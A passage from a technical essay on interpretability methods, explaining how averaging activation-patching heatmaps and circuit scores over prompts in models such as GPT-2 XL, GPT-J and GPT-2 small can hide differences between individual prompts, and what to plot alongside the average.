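Averaging can turn narrow peaks at different layers into a broad band. Suppose ten prompts each have a value of 1 at one layer and 0 at the rest, with the peak at layer 11 for the first prompt, layer 12 for the second, and so on up to layer 20. The mean is 0.1 at all ten layers, which looks like a computation they share, although a single layer does all of it on each prompt. If each patch covered a sliding window of five layers, the mean would reach 0.5 in the middle of the band.

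Figures from Meng and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in GPT-2 XL. They restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the probability of the right answer, which was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted one. The table compares the brightest cell of the average map with the average of each prompt's brightest cell. The share of the lost probability recovered is in brackets.

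| Outputs restored | Brightest cell of the average map | Brightest cell of each prompt, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 15.0% (0.35) | 23.6% (0.82) |
| Attention | 16.5% (0.43) | 19.4% (0.59) |

On a typical prompt, restoring some run of MLP outputs recovers most of the lost probability, but the average map has no cell above 0.35. Attention also peaks higher than MLPs in the average map, even though MLPs peak higher on single prompts. One explanation is that the best place to restore MLP outputs varies more from prompt to prompt than the best place to restore attention.

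Chance accounts for part of the gap, because the best of several hundred cells will look good even if the cells differ only at random. Meng and colleagues repeated each trace with ten draws of noise, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Choosing each prompt's best cell from five of the draws and measuring its effect on the other five would make the comparison fairer.

### The peaks of 652 facts

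Hase and colleagues plotted the peak layer for each of their 652 facts in GPT-J instead of averaging the curves. Many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually change, including some at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. Someone who saw only an average curve that peaked in the early-to-middle layers would not expect so many exceptions.

Some of the spread may come from the late site at the end of the prompt, which also appears in the average maps, rather than from facts that rely on different MLPs at the subject. For each layer, Hase and colleagues took the largest effect at any token. If a fact has one peak at the last subject token in layer 6 and a slightly higher one at the end of the prompt in layer 18, the plot counts it at layer 18. Separate plots for the two positions would show whether some of the late peaks arise this way.

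The sliding window also affects the plot, because it contains fewer layers near either end of the model. With a window of ten, the value at layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, so layer 5 has an advantage over the four before it. Hase and colleagues found that peaks clustered at layers 5 and 24 with this window, and that the clusters moved towards layers 1 and 28 as they made the window smaller. Their main plot uses a window of five, so the same effect could shift peaks within layers 1 to 3. It can't explain the peaks at layers 16 to 20, which are too far from the end of a 28-layer model.

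A peak layer also doesn't show how sharp the peak is. Hase and colleagues called a fact concentrated if no more than three layers, apart from the highest, reached half of the highest effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts passed. But the rule would exclude even a fact that depended on a single MLP, if that MLP was away from the ends of the model, because a window of five layers would produce five equal values, one more than the rule allows. The other 578 facts therefore need not be spread over many layers.

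### Rows that combine different kinds of token

Before averaging over prompts of different lengths, an experimenter has to decide which tokens belong in the same row. Meng and colleagues grouped them by their role in the sentence, with rows for the first, middle and last subject tokens and for the tokens that follow. Tokens in the same row can still carry very different information.

Individual traces of GPT-2 XL include several names whose last token is not decisive. The model's prediction of who made "Windows Media Player" depended mainly on "Windows", and its prediction that "Mitsubishi Electric" has its headquarters in Tokyo depended mainly on "Mitsubishi". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the decisive token was "Madame". "NTFS", a file system Microsoft developed, follows the usual pattern, with a decisive MLP effect at its last letter. In another prompt no part of the name was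 decisive, and the prediction that the person played the piano seemed to be a guess based on the word "performing".

Suppose each of 100 names has a value of 1 at one token and 0 elsewhere. That token is the last one for 70 names and the first one for the other 30. The average map shows 0.7 in the last-token row and 0.3 in the first-token row. Every name has exactly one decisive token, but a reader might think the map shows a main site and a weaker one that supports it.

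The rows of an averaged heatmap don't all include the same prompts. A two-token name has no middle token, so only longer names contribute to the middle row. In a one-token name, the same token is both first and last. If an experimenter averages the three middle tokens of a five-token name, and their values are 1, 0 and 0, the result is 0.33. The first token after the subject may be a verb, as in "The Space Needle is in downtown", or a comma, as in "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

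Aligning by role is still reasonable, since an averaged map needs a common axis and the last subject token is the first position where the model has processed the whole name. The early site in the average map shows that this position often matters, but its brightness depends partly on how many names in the dataset end in a generic word like "Electric". Separate maps for names with distinctive and generic last words would show how large this effect is.

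### Facts and grammar in GPT-2 XL

Niu and colleagues repeated the tracing experiment and found that many single facts don't show a clean division between an early MLP site and a late attention site. In one example, taken from the original paper, MLP outputs have an effect at both sites. The division does appear in the average over facts, but the average also includes a weaker MLP effect at the late site. They therefore argue that the example is not a negligible anomaly.

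We can't tell from the average how common such traces are. A faint late MLP effect could come from a strong effect in a few facts or a weak effect in many. The average does support a modest version of their claim, that the average map is compatible with a sizeable minority of facts having a different pattern.

They also traced grammatical agreement, using sentences such as "Tracy praises those lucky guys", where "those" requires a plural noun. The early MLP site and late attention site did not appear for these sentences, even after averaging. For subject-verb agreement, the two sites were less distinct and their order was reversed. The MLP effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35 and the attention effect at around layer 25, whereas the average factual map peaks at layer 17 for MLPs and layer 32 for attention.

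Each map covers only one kind of prompt, so averaging did not cause the difference between the factual and grammar maps. A combined average would blur their distinct patterns. The factual map shows how GPT-2 XL behaves on factual prompts and shouldn't be taken as a general description of the model.

### Different averages of the same effects

Even with the same prompts and patches, the average depends on when the experimenter divides by the total effect. Consider two prompts:

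| Prompt | Corrupted logit difference | Clean logit difference | Patched logit difference | Change from patch | Total effect | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Normalising each prompt and then averaging gives (0.5 + 3.0)/2 = 1.75. Adding up the changes and total effects before dividing gives 4.6/8.2 = 0.56. By one calculation the patch far overshoots the clean run, and by the other it restores a little over half of the gap. With $c_j$ for the change on prompt $j$ and $t_j$ for its total effect, the two averages are

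$$\text{mean ratio} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{c_j}{t_j} \qquad \text{pooled ratio} = \frac{\sum_j c_j}{\sum_j t_j}$$

The pooled ratio is a weighted mean of the normalised effects, with each prompt's total effect as its weight. Prompt 1 has 98% of the weight here. The mean ratio gives both prompts equal weight, so a prompt with a tiny total effect can dominate the result. If all prompts have the same total effect, the two averages are equal.

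The mean ratio suits questions about the typical prompt, and the pooled ratio suits questions about the dataset's combined gap. Both are more trustworthy if the experimenter first removes pairs that the model hardly distinguishes. Datta and colleagues, for example, kept only pairs with a total effect above 0.5 and a positive clean logit difference. That rule would remove prompt 2, making both averages 0.5. The averages would no longer describe similar prompts, so a caption should give the rule and the number of pairs it excluded.

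Datta and colleagues also combined several templates and word lengths in their heatmaps of letter counting, grouping tokens by whether they came before, at or after the altered part. To stop values near zero from diluting strong effects, they weighted each normalised effect $s_i$ by its own size:

$$\text{aggregate} = \frac{\sum_i |s_i|\, s_i}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

If one prompt has a value of 1 and nine have 0, this weighted aggregate is 1, while the ordinary mean is 0.1. A bright cell could therefore come from a single prompt. But the weighting also makes the negative result for Qwen2.5-3B more convincing. Its attention heads showed only weak effects, and a head that strongly restored the count on just a few prompts should have stood out. A head with effects of 0.6 on one prompt and −0.6 on another could still have gone unnoticed, because its aggregate is 0.

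Small denominators also affect scores for whole circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* examines a score called unfaithfulness. It compares how far the output moves when the prompt changes from corrupted to clean, once in the full model and once with only the circuit free to respond:

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{\text{response of the circuit}}{\text{response of the full model}}\right|$$

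The best score is 0. If the full model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 20, although the responses differ by only 0.2. If the responses are 0.8 and 0.4, the score is only 0.5, although they differ by 0.4, twice as much.

Most prompts from one subject-verb agreement template had low scores in GPT-2 small, but one scored about 20. That prompt scored 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and around 80 with a larger circuit. Extreme scores usually occurred where the full model's response was close to zero, while the difference before dividing by that response tended to grow with the response. The paper therefore calls this variation between prompts "largely benign".

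The scores varied just as much when each prompt had its own circuit, so averaging was not the main cause. The paper also explains that when the model's response is weak, its strongest connections contribute much less than usual, while the minor ones change little. A circuit of fixed size then leaves out a larger share of the total contribution.

This is a good reply to anyone who takes an extreme score as proof that a circuit has failed, and it applies equally to a normalised effect of 3.0 in a heatmap. Mixtures and cancellation are still a problem, because they can occur even when the total effect is large on every prompt.

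### How much effects vary between prompts and samples

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) patched each connection between components in GPT-2 small, such as the one from an attention head to a later MLP, on single prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With that spread, a connection with a mean effect of 0.2 would typically have values between about 0.1 and 0.3.

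Variation of this size doesn't prevent a precise estimate of the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean is about 0.02 for 20 prompts and 0.003 for 1,000. But researchers usually score connections with a faster, gradient-based approximation, and the standard deviation of those scores often exceeded their mean.

Méloux and colleagues then tested whether changing the dataset produces a different circuit. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. The table gives averages over three models and up to three tasks.

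| Change to the dataset | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap: resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than collecting new ones did. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats some of the rest, so it contains less variety than a fresh dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than the individual connections are to sampling.

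Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a gradient-based method that follows how each activation changes between the corrupted and clean prompts, whereas the usual one assumes steady change. Circuits found from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with the new method as with the usual one.

When researchers looked for a circuit separately for each subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. The researchers suggest that finding a single circuit for a task may be impossible, because the task can be worded in countless ways.

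This may not conflict with the overlap of 0.799 under paraphrasing, because the experiments differ. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits they had selected from averages over whole datasets, and they didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. An average over two groups of templates can be stable even if the groups use different circuits, much as the two peaks at layers 5 and 20 would reappear in every large sample.

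Neither paper measured the cells of a layer-by-token heatmap, so the figures don't apply directly to them. But the exact score for a connection is the same kind of measurement as a cell, a noising effect on one prompt, so cells very likely vary between prompts too. A residual state combines everything that has reached a position, so its effect may vary less than the effect of one connection.

The overlap figures apply least well to heatmaps. A circuit either includes or excludes each connection, so a small change in a score near the cut-off can change which connections it includes. In a heatmap, the same change would only alter a shade. Naming the brightest layer or listing the ten most important heads brings the problem back, because small score changes can also alter those selections.

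### When the average is the right quantity

An average is the right quantity for a question about a whole population of prompts. Méloux and colleagues define a component's importance as its expected effect over a distribution of prompts and corruptions. An engineer who has to choose one layer for an intervention on every prompt needs this average. In the example with layers 5 and 20, either choice would restore half the total effect on average. The average is also useful for comparing two models on the same prompts, or for reducing random variation when there is evidence that the model uses the same mechanism on all the prompts.

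A confidence interval around an average doesn't show whether individual prompts resemble that average. Meng and colleagues report 95% intervals for their average traces, which confirm that the peaks differ from the surrounding layers by more than sampling error. But if half of 1,000 prompts had a value of 1 and the rest had 0, the 95% interval around the mean would run from about 0.47 to 0.53, and no prompt would have a value inside it.

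Stability under resampling has the same limit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a circuit-finding method on many random subsamples of a dataset. They include a component if it appears in nearly all the resulting circuits, exclude it if it appears in almost none, and make no decision otherwise. If each subsample omits every prompt with probability $p$ and the required level of agreement is $\tau$, a decision holds with high confidence for any dataset within

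$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions. For example, $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$ give $r = 5$. In GPT-2 small, the method produced circuits with up to 80% fewer connections and no loss of accuracy.

The same voting could show which cells of a heatmap have a stable average above a threshold, but not whether individual prompts match that average. In the example with layers 5 and 20, both cells would exceed a threshold of 0.3 in nearly every large subsample, even though half the prompts have a value of 0 in each cell.

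### What to plot beside the average

A direct way to detect a mixture is to plot the patching effect at one token role, such as the last subject token, with layers as columns and prompts as rows, sorted by peak layer. If some prompts peak at layer 5 and the rest at layer 20, they form two separate blocks, while scattered peaks form a diagonal. A histogram of peak layers takes less space, but it should come with the height of each peak, because even a nearly flat curve has a highest point.

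Quantiles are more compact. In maps of the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, for instance, the head with effects of 0.6 and −0.6 would be negative in one map and positive in another. But these maps can't show which values belong to the same prompt. At layers 5 and 20, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 0 and 1 whether each prompt depends on only one of the layers or half the prompts depend on both and the other half on neither. A scatter plot of the two cells, with one point per prompt, would distinguish these cases.

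For larger grids, an experimenter can cluster the prompts by their whole heatmaps and publish an average for each cluster. Clustering methods will divide even random variation into groups, so the clusters are more credible if they match something the experimenter knew in advance, such as the template or the order of the names, or if they reappear when the experimenter reruns the traces with new noise.

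The best way to test whether a peak generalises is to measure it on templates that were not used to find it. The experimenter chooses the layer and position using one set of templates, then reports the effect at that location separately for each of the remaining templates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives an example of what can go wrong without this test. The researchers found a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt, but when they patched it on another, the model favoured singular verbs.
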